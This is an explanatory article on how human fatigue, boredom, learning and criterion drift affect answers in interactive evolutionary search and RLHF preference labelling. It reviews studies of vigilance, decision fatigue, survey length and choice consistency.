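# Human fatigue in interactive optimisation and feedback collection

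## When people are the source of the answers

Interactive optimisation is a computer search in which a person judges how good each candidate is. Designers and engineers use it when nobody can write a formula for "good", as with the look of a car body or the sound of a hearing aid. In feedback collection, a similar practice in machine learning, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers use their judgments to train the next version. Both practices depend on people giving long series of answers, which tires them. Fatigue here means a change in a person, caused by sustained mental work, that makes further effort feel harder and may lower performance.

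The oracle is the person or system that answers the questions a search or training run depends on. Here it is usually a person, and the term does not imply that the answers are right. A query is one question put to the oracle, such as a request for a rating, a label or a choice between two options. A session is an unbroken series of queries answered by one person.

### One round of each

*Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of some 250 papers, describes SBART, a program for making abstract pictures. The user sees 20 pictures at once, each produced by a mathematical expression that turns a pixel's position into a colour. She picks the pictures she likes, and the program recombines and randomly alters their expressions to draw 20 new ones. This cycle, called a generation, repeats until she is satisfied with a picture.

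Interactive evolutionary computation is evolutionary search (the genetic algorithm is its best-known form) in which a person's judgment replaces the fitness score that a computer would otherwise calculate. In some systems, the person gives a rating on a scale of several levels. In SBART, the person answers only yes or no, but must still make 20 small judgments to evaluate 20 pictures.

The other round takes place in a data-labelling project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, which collected judgments of chatbot replies for the chip company NVIDIA. A paid rater reads a conversation and two candidate replies to its last message, each from a different language model. She chooses one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marks both replies as invalid, and then writes a sentence or two to justify her choice.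 A query that asks which of two options is better is called a preference comparison. The average conversation is 2,638 characters long and the average reply 1,695, so the rater reads about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words, to answer one query.

Three to five people judge each item independently. The team keeps the three grades that agree most closely, averages them, and uses the result to train a reward model, which learns from people's judgments to score outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

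The SBART user sees the effect of a careless click on the next screen and can correct it. The rater gets no such feedback, because her answer is combined with tens of thousands of others and any mistake shows up much later in a model's behaviour, if anyone notices it at all.

### How many answers an algorithm needs and how many a person gives

Evolutionary search was developed with computers judging the candidates, and computers do not get tired. *SNEAK* (Lustosa, Patel and colleagues, 2021), a paper on interactive search in software engineering, gives 100 candidates over 100 generations as a typical size for the traditional approach. A person who spent five seconds on each of those 10,000 judgments would need almost 14 hours without a break.

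According to Takagi, fatigue limits a human judge to 10 or 20 generations in practice. The number of candidates per generation is also limited, because pictures have to fit on one screen and a listener can remember only so many sounds. SBART shows 20 pictures per screen, so 10 to 20 generations require 200 to 400 judgments, or 2 to 4 per cent of what the conventional search would use.

Takagi described this limit as what is usual in normal use and cited no experiment for it. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, repeat the figure as 10 to 20 generations per session, citing Takagi. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *What Should an LLM Know?*, cite the same survey for the claim that users tire "after only a few judgments", which is much stricter than Takagi's figure, since ten screens of 20 pictures are 200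 judgments. It seems best to treat the limit as a rule of thumb from people who built such systems, mostly for pictures and sounds, and not as a measured threshold that carries over to other tasks.

Fatigue limits how far one person can take a search. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve images from screens of 15 candidates, the well-known picture of a skull took 74 generations. Woolley and Stanley argue that most of the significant discoveries lie beyond the reach of one user's session. Picbreeder's visitors reached them by continuing from one another's images.

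RLHF projects get around the ceiling by using many raters. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 raters for 40,476 finished items. They retained three grades per item, which makes over 120,000 judgments, or about 19 per rater. But fatigue depends on how many judgments a rater makes in one sitting, which this average doesn't show.

### From biomorphs to chatbots

Richard Dawkins produced the first work in this line in 1986. His program drew branching, insect-like figures, "biomorphs", from a handful of genes that set the number and angle of the branches. The user chose a figure and the program mutated it. Artists and artificial-life researchers took up the idea in the 1990s, and engineers later applied it to hearing aids and industrial design. Takagi's survey then listed human fatigue as one of the main technical problems. Much research since has tried to ask people less or to train a surrogate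 model to answer for them, but Pei and Takagi (2018), who counted 1,267 papers in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, still named user fatigue as the main issue. RLHF came from a different community. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces it from early work on control problems through text summarisation and instruction-following to the release of ChatGPT, which made it famous. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers describe a routine operation in which human choices between two outputs arrived in weekly batches. RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Developers can train models on mathematics and code by checking the answers automatically, but they still want people's judgments where no such check exists. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring human specialists to label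 data.

### A formula for how reliably people choose

Most work on preference comparisons rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a person picks one of them. With a factor for the person's reliability added, it reads:

p = σ(β × (score of A − score of B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability that the person chooses A. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and gives 0.5 when the scores are equal. As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out, only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The factor β is the choice consistency, or how reliably a person picks the option she values more. Setting β = 1 gives the plain Bradley–Terry formula.

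If option A is better than option B by one point, a person with β = 3 chooses A with probability σ(3), about 0.95, while a person with β = 0.5 chooses it with probability σ(0.5), about 0.62, even though both hold the same view of what is good. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which uses a factor of this kind to simulate noisy comparisons, notes that every choice is a coin flip at β = 0 and that the better option always wins as β grows without limit.

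The simplest way to represent fatigue in the formula is to lower β, but an analyst can't distinguish a lower β from a smaller score difference using the choices alone, because they depend only on the product of the two. A consistency of 0.5 with a gap of one point gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a consistency of 3 with a gap of one sixth of a point. If answers on a pair split 62 to 38, the difference may be clear and the raters careless, or the difference may be small. To tell which, the analyst needs a common reference, such as judgements of the same pairs by other people or by the same person when fresh. Some variants of the model use one rater to calibrate another. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), for example, discusses versions that weight each rater's answers by an estimate of that rater's quality.

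A person's scores can also change while her consistency stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the formula with scores that depend on the rater's state at the time, such as her mood or attention. Their paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but has no measurements yet. Suppose a rater scores a detailed reply one point above a short one in the morning and one point below it in the afternoon. She picks the detailed reply 73 per cent of the time in the morning and 27 per cent in the afternoon. Pooling equal numbers of choices from each half of the day gives 50 per cent, the same result as a rater with β = 0, even though she was never guessing.

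### Fatigue and its look-alikes

That rater is one example of a wider difficulty. Several things other than fatigue make answers change over a session.

A rater who is fatigued after three hours of checking code still wants to get the next comparison right, but misses a bug she would have caught at nine in the morning. Boredom can set in without such effort. A user who meets a fifth screen of near-identical chairs stops looking at them properly, but pays attention again when an odd one appears. Writers on interactive search do not always distinguish the two. *A Comparison of Meta-heuristic Search for Interactive Software Design* (2012) calls for searches to converge quickly so that the work does not become tedious, and treats fatigue under the same heading.

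Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to move on instead of working out the best one. It can begin with the first query, such as when a rater paid per comparison picks the longer reply in every pair without reading either. Tired people may well satisfice more, but rested people in a hurry do it too.

In criterion drift, a person keeps judging carefully, but their standard changes. For example, a user might set out to evolve a sober family car and, twenty screens later, be choosing the designs with the strangest headlights. Woolley and Stanley expect users to shift their criteria and consider this a strength of interactive search, because it lets people pursue unplanned discoveries. Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, likewise found that preferences changed easily during interaction.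 For a reward model, the same shift is a problem, because developers usually pool early and late answers as if they all reflected one standard.

Raters' answers also improve as they learn the task. For example, a new rater might overlook the instruction to mark down replies in the wrong language, notice it at item 30, and apply it from then on.

Raters sometimes disagree because the item is ambiguous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds that raters interpret the word "helpful" differently, for example as informative or as emotionally supportive. A rater who keeps to her own interpretation will disagree with her colleagues but remain consistent with herself. The paper also draws on decades of survey research in which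 people answered questions on which they had no settled opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever was salient. Such a person may answer the same query differently an hour later, even if she is well rested.

Suppose a team repeats 20 early queries at the end of a session, and a rater changes her answer on seven of them. Each of these explanations fits, and each also lowers the estimate of β if the analyst holds the scores fixed and uses the whole session. The right response depends on the cause. If the rater was tired, her early answers are more reliable. If she was learning, a rule that discards the end of every session would remove her best work. If the item is ambiguous, there may be no wrong answer to remove, and a break will not resolve the ambiguity.

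Telling the causes apart requires knowing something about how the rater spent the day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that RLHF datasets often include timestamps and, less reliably, rater identities, but usually omit time on task, breaks and workload.

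## Why answers can get worse as a session goes on

Time on task belongs in the records because people get worse at some kinds of work the longer they do it. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer signals as their watches wore on. He conducted the first systematic studies of the problem, as Rann and Almor (2025) recount in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*. Psychologists call it the vigilance decrement, a fall in performance over time on tasks that need sustained attention. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but add that more than 75 years of research have produced no single theory that fully explains it. The theories matter to anyone planning to collect feedback because they imply different remedies.

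### Three explanations and the remedies they favour

The traditional explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, such as working memory capacity. A rater who keeps one long reply in mind while she reads another would use some of it on every query. If this is right, harder questions and a faster pace should make her answers worsen sooner. A break should help if it lasts long enough for the resource to recover, but a bonus should do little for a rater who has already run it down. Borghetti, Curley and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid framework of fatigue*, report that the main complaint against these theories is that they leave the resource vague. Without a separate way to measure the resource, a researcher can explain any decline by saying that it ran out.

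Other researchers blame monotony. They think a dull task makes the rater less alert and lets her attention drift. On this view, harder questions might even help. A break would help by interrupting the monotony, so switching tasks might work as well as resting. Pay would matter only if it made the rater more alert, which a fixed hourly rate probably wouldn't.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, proposed instead that people weigh the costs and benefits of carrying on. A rater who continues gives up other uses of the same mental abilities, such as planning her evening. When those alternatives look better than the next comparison, she puts in less effort. *When do we experience effort?* (2026), which argues against accounts of this kind, quotes their view that the feeling of effort is a person's conscious measurement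 of the costs of carrying on. If they are right, pay should help, provided that it rewards careful answers. A flat fee per comparison rewards speed and gives her a reason to satisfice. Harder questions should make her reduce her effort sooner, unless they also interest her more, and a break gives her time for whatever she was putting off.

Borghetti and colleagues build on a related theory, in which a person who notices her work slipping can either try harder and put up with the strain, or lower her standard and feel better. A rater who keeps trying harder may give steady answers for hours while growing increasingly tired, so steady answers do not prove that she is not tired.

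The evidence points to a mixture of causes. Lupiáñez and colleagues summarise recent experiments in which raising people's motivation and interest reduced both their mind wandering and the decline in their performance. That is hard to explain if a resource has simply run out. Rann and Almor tried to separate the explanations by having 123 people follow a target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to signals that came sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly. Overload should cause a decline at the fast pace and monotony a decline at the slow one, while people who weigh effort against benefit might neglect one task to keep up the other. The decline began at different times on different measures, especially at the fast pace, and Rann and Almor concluded that all three explanations played some part. Rating chatbot replies is little like 12 minutes of simulated driving,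 though, so the balance could be quite different there.

All three explanations suggest that breaks help, so a planner can schedule breaks without deciding which explanation is right. Borghetti and colleagues cite a review in which pauses of under three minutes led to better performance. The explanations differ most on how difficult the questions should be. Easier questions should help overloaded raters but could make matters worse for bored ones.

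### How soon performance falls, and on what tasks

Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues (2021) report in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* that the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, with half of it in the first 15. The decline comes earlier when the task is harder.

These figures are for vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare events. One task that Kamrud and colleagues used imitates air traffic control. Every two seconds, two white lines representing aircraft appear on a screen for less than a third of a second. The participant presses a key only if the aircraft are on a collision course, which happens in 3.3 per cent of displays, or about once a minute. The main part of the task has 1,600 displays and lasts about 53 minutes without a break.

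Performance also declines on tasks that demand constant answers, but the decline can be small. In *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues, 2022), participants saw the names of colours printed in ink of a different colour and, depending on a cue, either read the word aloud or named the ink. They did this 888 times in just under half an hour. A score that combined response time and errors worsened by about 3 per cent between the first and last quarters of the session. Participants who reported more boredom tended to decline more, but the correlation was modest (0.33 in size) and doesn't establish which caused the other.

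Performance can decline further in longer sessions. Mangin and colleagues cite an experiment in which reaction times rose by 5.2 per cent and missed signals by 71 per cent after three hours, so someone monitoring only speed would have noticed very little change.

Comparing two texts differs from all of these tasks. The person watching for aircraft misses two displays if she looks away for five seconds, but a rater who looks away still has both replies on her screen when she looks back. The rater also sets her own pace and has to answer every query, so when she tires she gives worse answers rather than missing signals in the ordinary sense. Her work is harder in another way, because she must understand two long replies and remember the first while she reads the second.

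The decline seen in vigilance tasks may differ in kind from any decline in preference comparisons. A watcher can miss an aircraft because she no longer sees the difference between a safe path and a dangerous one, or because she now wants stronger evidence before she presses the key. Lupiáñez and colleagues call for methods that separate these two causes. They also cite a 2026 paper by McCarley and colleagues, which attributes the decline to changes in bias, lapses of attention and guessing, with no loss of sensitivity. A rater comparing replies can also lapse or guess, because she can click without reading. But she must choose one reply or the other, so reluctance to report a signal has no clear counterpart in her task.

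The figures of 20 and 35 minutes come from a different kind of work, so it would be a mistake to use them as session limits for raters. They are still a reason to expect performance to decline within the first hour of monotonous work.

### Ego depletion and the parole judges

Decision fatigue is the more specific claim that making decisions makes later decisions worse. If this is true, it applies strongly to raters and users of interactive search, because they spend nearly the whole session making decisions.

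The claim grew out of ego depletion, a theory from the 1990s that self-control draws on a supply that any effortful act reduces. In the standard experiment, one group does a demanding task and another does an easy one, then both do the same second task. The theory predicts that the first group will do worse on it. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, reports that 23 laboratories tested this with 2,142 participants and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, note that several preregistered tests, in which researchers fix their analysis in advance, have failed to reproduce the effect. They describe a move away from depletion towards explanations based on motivation and attention.

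Some smaller experiments still find an effect. Mangin and colleagues' participants held a handgrip for about 8 per cent less time after the half hour of colour words than after watching a documentary. Mangin and colleagues accept that such results can have causes other than fatigue, especially when the first task lasts only three to ten minutes. People may be less motivated for the second task.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, each divided into three sessions by two food breaks. Judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions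 tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of refusing. Consistent with this, approvals took longer than refusals, at 7.4 minutes against 5.2. When the analysis included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the former predicted refusals. This seemed to implicate making decisions rather than the passage of time, though Danziger and colleagues cautioned that the two measures were highly correlated.

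The argument holds only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, obtained data from 12 hearing days and interviewed people involved in the process, including three attorneys and a judge. Glöckner reports that they concluded the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they allowed for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether it was still as steep.

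Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same curve. His simulated judge hears cases in random order and decides them all correctly, but will not start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. With five minutes left, 46 per cent of the cases that would end in refusal fit in the remaining time, against 12 per cent of those that would end in approval. Refusals therefore fill the late positions, and the postponed approvals go to the front of the next session.

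This explanation requires the judge to guess roughly how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues maintain that judges knew no details in advance. Without that foresight, the simulation produced a drop of only about 15 per cent, partly because of how Danziger and colleagues had trimmed the last cases from each session. The judges may still have tired, but Glöckner's work means that nobody can use the famous curve to measure how much. The same thing could happen on a rating platform, where a rater with five minutes left might leave the long conversations for the morning.

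### The test on Swedish nurses

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* to avoid these problems. They developed their method on a first data set of 203,100 medical judgments, and a journal accepted their plan before they had access to a second one.

The data came from 1177, a Swedish national phone line where nurses give medical advice. Nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". Andersson and colleagues predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their usual rating for the type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would rate calls as more urgent, because that is the safe choice when finding out more would take effort.

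The main comparison used calls from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in an essentially random order, so neither got the harder patients. A second comparison used runs of at least five calls in quick succession before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

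| Comparison | Choosing the usual rating (odds ratio) | Urgency of rating (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Late in morning shift against early in afternoon shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the ranges in brackets are 95 per cent credible intervals. On all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue made no difference than if it had the predicted effect. Andersson and colleagues had planned to detect an odds ratio of 1.5 or a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They chose values half the size of an effect found in an orthopaedic clinic, where the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40 to 20 per cent over a half-day shift. All four ranges exclude effects that large. They do not exclude a slight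 effect, and the urgency ratings in the afternoon overlap lean a little in the predicted direction.

The full data set covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used far fewer. The shift comparison for urgency used 9,648 calls, and the one around breaks used 3,794. Andersson and colleagues accepted these smaller samples to compare like with like. Across the whole day, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at six in the evening and 21.1 per cent at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think it more likely that this rise occurred because different patients call at different hours, for instance once their local clinic has closed, but an analyst who used time of day to measure fatigue would have attributed it to fatigue.

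The result is good evidence against a large effect in this kind of work, but it applies only partly to rating. The nurses took about 21 calls in a shift of six to eight hours, averaged nearly five minutes between calls, and had software to guide their questions. Someone comparing chatbot replies back to back gets less rest and perhaps less support. The researchers did not measure how tired the nurses felt. They also had no record of the correct rating for each call, so they could detect a shift in the nurses' judgments but could not count their mistakes.

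### Studies that do report an effect

In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) analysed 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian doctors. They expected doctors to drift towards whatever took less effort. They assumed that prescribing antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) was easier than explaining a refusal. For cholesterol-lowering statins and osteoporosis drugs, they assumed it was easier not to prescribe, since the doctor would have to raise the subject and persuade the patient.

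For every 15 additional patients a doctor had seen that day, the odds of an antibiotic prescription rose by 8.7 per cent. The odds fell by 21.9 per cent for statins and by 25 per cent for osteoporosis drugs. Opioid prescriptions did not change, and benzodiazepine prescriptions fell slightly, although they were expected to rise. The first three patterns appeared again in data from 2000 to 2003, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

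Fatigue may not be the cause. Maier and colleagues used a patient's place in the day's sequence as a proxy for the doctor's tiredness. They adjusted for the patient's age and sex, the day of the week and several other factors, but their list does not include the reason for the visit. If routine check-ups fill the morning and people with sudden infections get the late appointments, the same pattern would appear even if the doctor never tired.

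Earnings forecasts are better evidence in one way, because they can be checked against actual earnings. Choudhury and Saravanan's review includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. But the analysts chose the order and covered the important firms first, so the later forecasts may have been worse because the analysts cared less about those firms.

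Maier and colleagues also cite an earlier study of nurses on a medical helpline, who made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break. The Swedish nurses did similar work, but the result was the opposite. Andersson and colleagues suspect that researchers in this field have too much freedom, because they can usually interpret whatever change they observe as the easy option. Studies have treated refusing parole, prescribing an antibiotic and failing to prescribe a statin as signs of the same fatigue. Choudhury and Saravanan assembled 23 studies of decision fatigue, but many of them infer tiredness from the clock or the order of cases, so the number of studies settles little.

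### Minutes or decisions

It is well established that performance falls on long, monotonous tasks, because researchers have found this repeatedly under controlled conditions. Whether making decisions in itself wears out judgment is still contested. The laboratory effect behind that claim largely failed to appear in the large replication study, and most of the field studies that support it have not ruled out changes in the cases as the explanation. Even if the claim is wrong, fatigue could still harm a rater's work, because comparing texts for hours is tedious.

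What a planner should limit depends on whether monotony or deciding makes answers worse. If monotony does, the useful limit is on time spent without a change or a rest, and 40 quick comparisons may do no more harm than ten slow ones that take the same total time. If deciding does, the number of queries matters however long they take. Time and the number of queries rise together in most sessions, as they did for the parole judges. A team could separate their effects by giving some raters short items and others long ones for the same length of time, then comparing how their answers change.

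## How many questions people can answer before quality falls

Each extra question in a survey or other feedback task provides more data, but people may answer it less carefully than the one before. Researchers have studied this in long interviews and in long series of choices. In the better studies, they put the questions in random order, which avoids the problem with the parole hearings, where the late cases differed from the early ones. The results still do not agree on a limit, partly because "quality" can mean how much people leave out, how consistently they choose, or how often they are right.

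### What people leave out of long questionnaires

In *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people invited to a web survey in Croatia that it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Three quarters of those told 10 minutes started the survey, and fewer started when the announced time was longer. *Surely Shorter is Better?* describes a smaller effect of length in a 2021 Austrian experiment with two self-completion versions of the European Social Survey. The 35-minute version had only a slightly higher response rate than the 50-minute one.

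Galesic and Bosnjak found that people who started the survey answered later questions faster and more uniformly. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) report that these respondents also left more questions blank near the end and wrote shorter answers to open questions. Justifying a choice in a sentence or two is also answering an open question, so a rater who has to justify every choice might start writing shorter justifications before her choices get worse.

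Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, measured the effect of a question's position in household interviews with about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi. The interviews took roughly two and a half hours. Everyone spent about the first 80 minutes on the same questions, then answered three more blocks in one of six randomly assigned orders, so the same question could be asked as much as half an hour later for one person than for another.

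Some questions had no set list of answers, such as how many times the respondent had sent money to others in the past month. On four of the five topics covered this way, an extra hour of interviewing beforehand reduced the number of items people reported by 26 to 64 per cent. For other topics, the interviewer read out a list, for example of about 35 foods, and asked about each item. The number reported fell by 10 to 19 per cent on four of these topics and showed no clear change on the other five. Reported spending on food fell by a quarter. The half-hour delays used in the experiment would have had about half these effects. The figures apply only to the later part of a long interview, because Jeong and colleagues did not reorder anything in the first 80 minutes.

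Jeong and colleagues then ran the same test in phone interviews of 30 to 40 minutes. By that point, the respondents had been answering the same questions every two months for more than a year, so they had had plenty of chances to learn that saying "no" avoids follow-up questions, and anyone who wanted to save time that way could do so from the start of the interview. People still reported less when a topic came late, by about as much as in the long interviews. Jeong and colleagues take this as a sign that mental burden is an important cause. They do not rule out satisficing, though, because people in the long interviews also tended to report fewer animals when the livestock questions came late, and they are unlikely to have forgotten owning a cow.

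Other studies have found losses over shorter delays. *Are we done yet?* reports that respondents in rural Ghana named 2.2 per cent fewer activities for a household member listed one place later. The average total loss was about one activity in twelve, and closer to one in nine for women and young people. Jeong and colleagues cite a phone survey in Ethiopia in which a 15-minute delay lowered the reported variety of people's diets by 8 to 17 per cent. They also cite an experiment with Kenyan farmers in which the order of the questions made no difference.

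All these respondents could leave things out, which a rater comparing chatbot replies usually can't do. Series of choices are closer to her work.

### Choices can become more consistent before they become less so

Transport economists have studied repeated choices by asking people to choose between invented journeys, such as a slow, cheap route and a fast one with a toll. Each person makes several of these choices, and the economists use the answers to estimate how much people would pay to save an hour. Their model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, and they call the choice consistency, β, the scale.

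Much of the worry about fatigue in these surveys goes back to Bradley and Daly, who reported in 1994 that β fell significantly over a series of up to 16 choices between two options. In *Not bored yet* (2012), Hess, Hensher and the same Daly objected that researchers had relied too heavily on this one data set, and they repeated the test on five surveys from four countries.

Hess and colleagues used surveys that had put the choices in a random order for each person, so a change in β over the session could not come from harder choices at the end. They set β to 1 for the first choice and estimated it separately for each later one. The estimates for the last choice in eight of their nine samples were as follows.

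| Sample | People | Choices each | β at the last choice | Statistically different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | No |
| Atlanta toll road, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Atlanta toll road, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | Yes |
| British rail travel | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | No |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 | No |
| Other Danish travellers | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 | Yes |
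| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | No |
| Other Sydney drivers | 205 | 16 | 1.09 | No |

In the ninth sample, 304 Australian commuters each made 16 choices and showed no sign of fatigue either. Two of the Atlanta samples became more consistent, which suggests learning. If two options are one point apart, a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at a β of 1 and 77 per cent of the time at a β of 1.23.

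The Danish travellers who were not commuting look like an exception, since their β fell to 0.35 at the second choice and only partly recovered. Hess and colleagues traced this to the first choice, where many people simply picked the option on the left and travel time had no significant influence on their answers. That habit is easy to predict, so their estimated β was high. Once they started to weigh time against cost, they became harder to predict and their β fell. An analyst who looked only at β would have mistaken this closer attention for fatigue after one question.

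These results rule out a steep, general decline over 8 to 16 choices, but not a slight one. In the smaller samples, the estimates vary so much from one choice to the next that a fall of 10 or 20 per cent would be hard to see. Among the other Sydney drivers, for example, β was 0.81 at the fourth choice and 1.54 at the fifth.

Hess and colleagues suggest a reason why Bradley and Daly found something different. The 1994 survey had each person rank nine options by choosing between pairs until the full order was clear. People made 13 choices on average, so they saw the same options repeatedly and may have got bored. If so, the result could matter more for feedback collection than for transport surveys. Raters who rank several replies to one prompt by comparing pairs also see each reply several times, and users of interactive search see similar designs on screen after screen.

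Hess and colleagues also reviewed more than a dozen earlier studies, most of which found either no fatigue or some learning. A few found learning followed by fatigue. In a study of route choice, answers improved over the first nine choices and then got worse, while in another study they got worse after six. Answers also improved and then got worse in an experiment with 96 choices. But in a study with 16 choices, the last was the most reliable and the least reliable were in the middle. It would be wrong to take six or nine as a general limit.

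The changes in β had almost no effect on the results the surveys were designed to produce. In the third Atlanta sample, the estimated value of an hour saved was $8.12 when Hess and colleagues ignored the changes and $8.09 when they allowed for them. People's priorities changed more. As the session went on, travellers in that sample gave more weight to tolls and travel time and less to the inconvenience of carrying extra passengers. Most such shifts across the surveys looked random, but some may reflect people working out what they want as they choose, so early answers are not necessarily the best ones for training a reward model.

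Political scientists tested a longer series in 2015. They recruited 4,921 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each of them $1.25 to make 30 choices, each between two imaginary candidates for US president. Each worker saw between 4 and 20 facts about every candidate, always including education and party. If workers stopped reading, these facts should have had less influence on their choices.

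On the first choice, education changed the probability that a worker picked a candidate by 18.6 percentage points, and party changed it by 26.3. These effects were 15.2 and 23.8 points on the second choice, and 14.0 and 23.3 on the thirtieth. Most of the fall came between the first and second choices, much too early for fatigue to explain it. The same stability appeared in a separate sample of 1,613 people from a commercial survey company.

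The researchers also checked facts other than party, including age, military service and positions on policy, and found similar results. So the stability probably does not come from careless workers choosing by party, which they could do in a second or two without reading anything else. But the workers were used to surveys and the subject was familiar, and the researchers expected that people might tire sooner with more complex material.

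### Who is still answering at the end

The longest series of questions come from crowd work, where people spend weeks or months repeating the same task. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined nine million annotations from Mechanical Turk to test whether such workers tire or satisfice over time. They found that the quality of the work was extremely stable.

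Average accuracy can hold steady while individual raters get worse, because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. Suppose 100 raters start a long job, and half of them are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 70 per cent, for an average of 80 per cent. If every rater's accuracy then falls by five percentage points, but 40 of the 50 weaker raters quit, the 60 who remain are right nearly 82 per cent of the time on average. The project's accuracy appears to have improved even though every rater got worse.

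Hata and colleagues observed this kind of selection when they varied how accurate workers had to be for the project to accept their work. Workers below the threshold left without improving, while those above it carried on as before. But selection is unlikely to explain all of the stability, because they could predict a worker's long-term accuracy from her first five tasks, which would be difficult if individual workers had changed much.

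Findings from months of crowd work are less useful for planning a single session. A crowd worker who feels tired can stop and come back the next day, but a rater on a fixed shift can't. The crowd worker's accuracy might drop in the third hour of a long sitting, but if she rarely works that long, her record over several months would hardly show it.

Selection also affects questionnaires. Revilla and Hoehne cite research in which more people abandoned longer online surveys. The answers at the end of such a survey come from the more persistent respondents, so they probably understate how much quality would have fallen if everyone had finished. The study that asked for 30 choices between presidential candidates does not have this problem, because hardly anyone dropped out.

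### Faster answers in an interactive search

In interactive search, a person's early answers determine what she sees later, so a researcher can't simply shuffle the questions. Ramírez, Romero and Ventura (2024) faced this problem in *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures*, when they asked nine people with 2 to 17 years of software development experience to judge plans for dividing a program into components. The search paused three times and showed three plans each time, so each person made nine evaluations in a session of less than an hour.

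People spent the most time on the plans at the first stop and became faster later. On a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 8 (completely agree), their average rating was 5.13 for the statement that they had paid more attention at the beginning and 3.44 for the statement that the session was too long.

People may answer faster because they are tired or because they have learned to read the diagrams. Ramírez and colleagues think both happened, with interest falling as skill grew. They did not measure whether the later judgments were worse, so we can't tell from their timings which mattered more.

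The plans also improved as the search went on, so participants tended to point out bad components at first and good ones later. In 22 per cent of cases they expressed no preference. This was not necessarily a sign of fatigue, because some said that they were unsure and others that they wanted to see what the program would do without their help. With only nine participants, the experiment is more useful as a warning about how to interpret such data than as a measurement of fatigue.

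### Why the results conflict

The studies kept people working for very different lengths of time. Eight or 16 choices between routes probably take minutes, while the household interviews lasted hours. It is quite possible that people can make 30 quick choices without any loss of quality and still do badly in the third hour of an interview. Length is not the whole explanation, though, because people in the phone interviews reported less at the end, after only 30 to 40 minutes.

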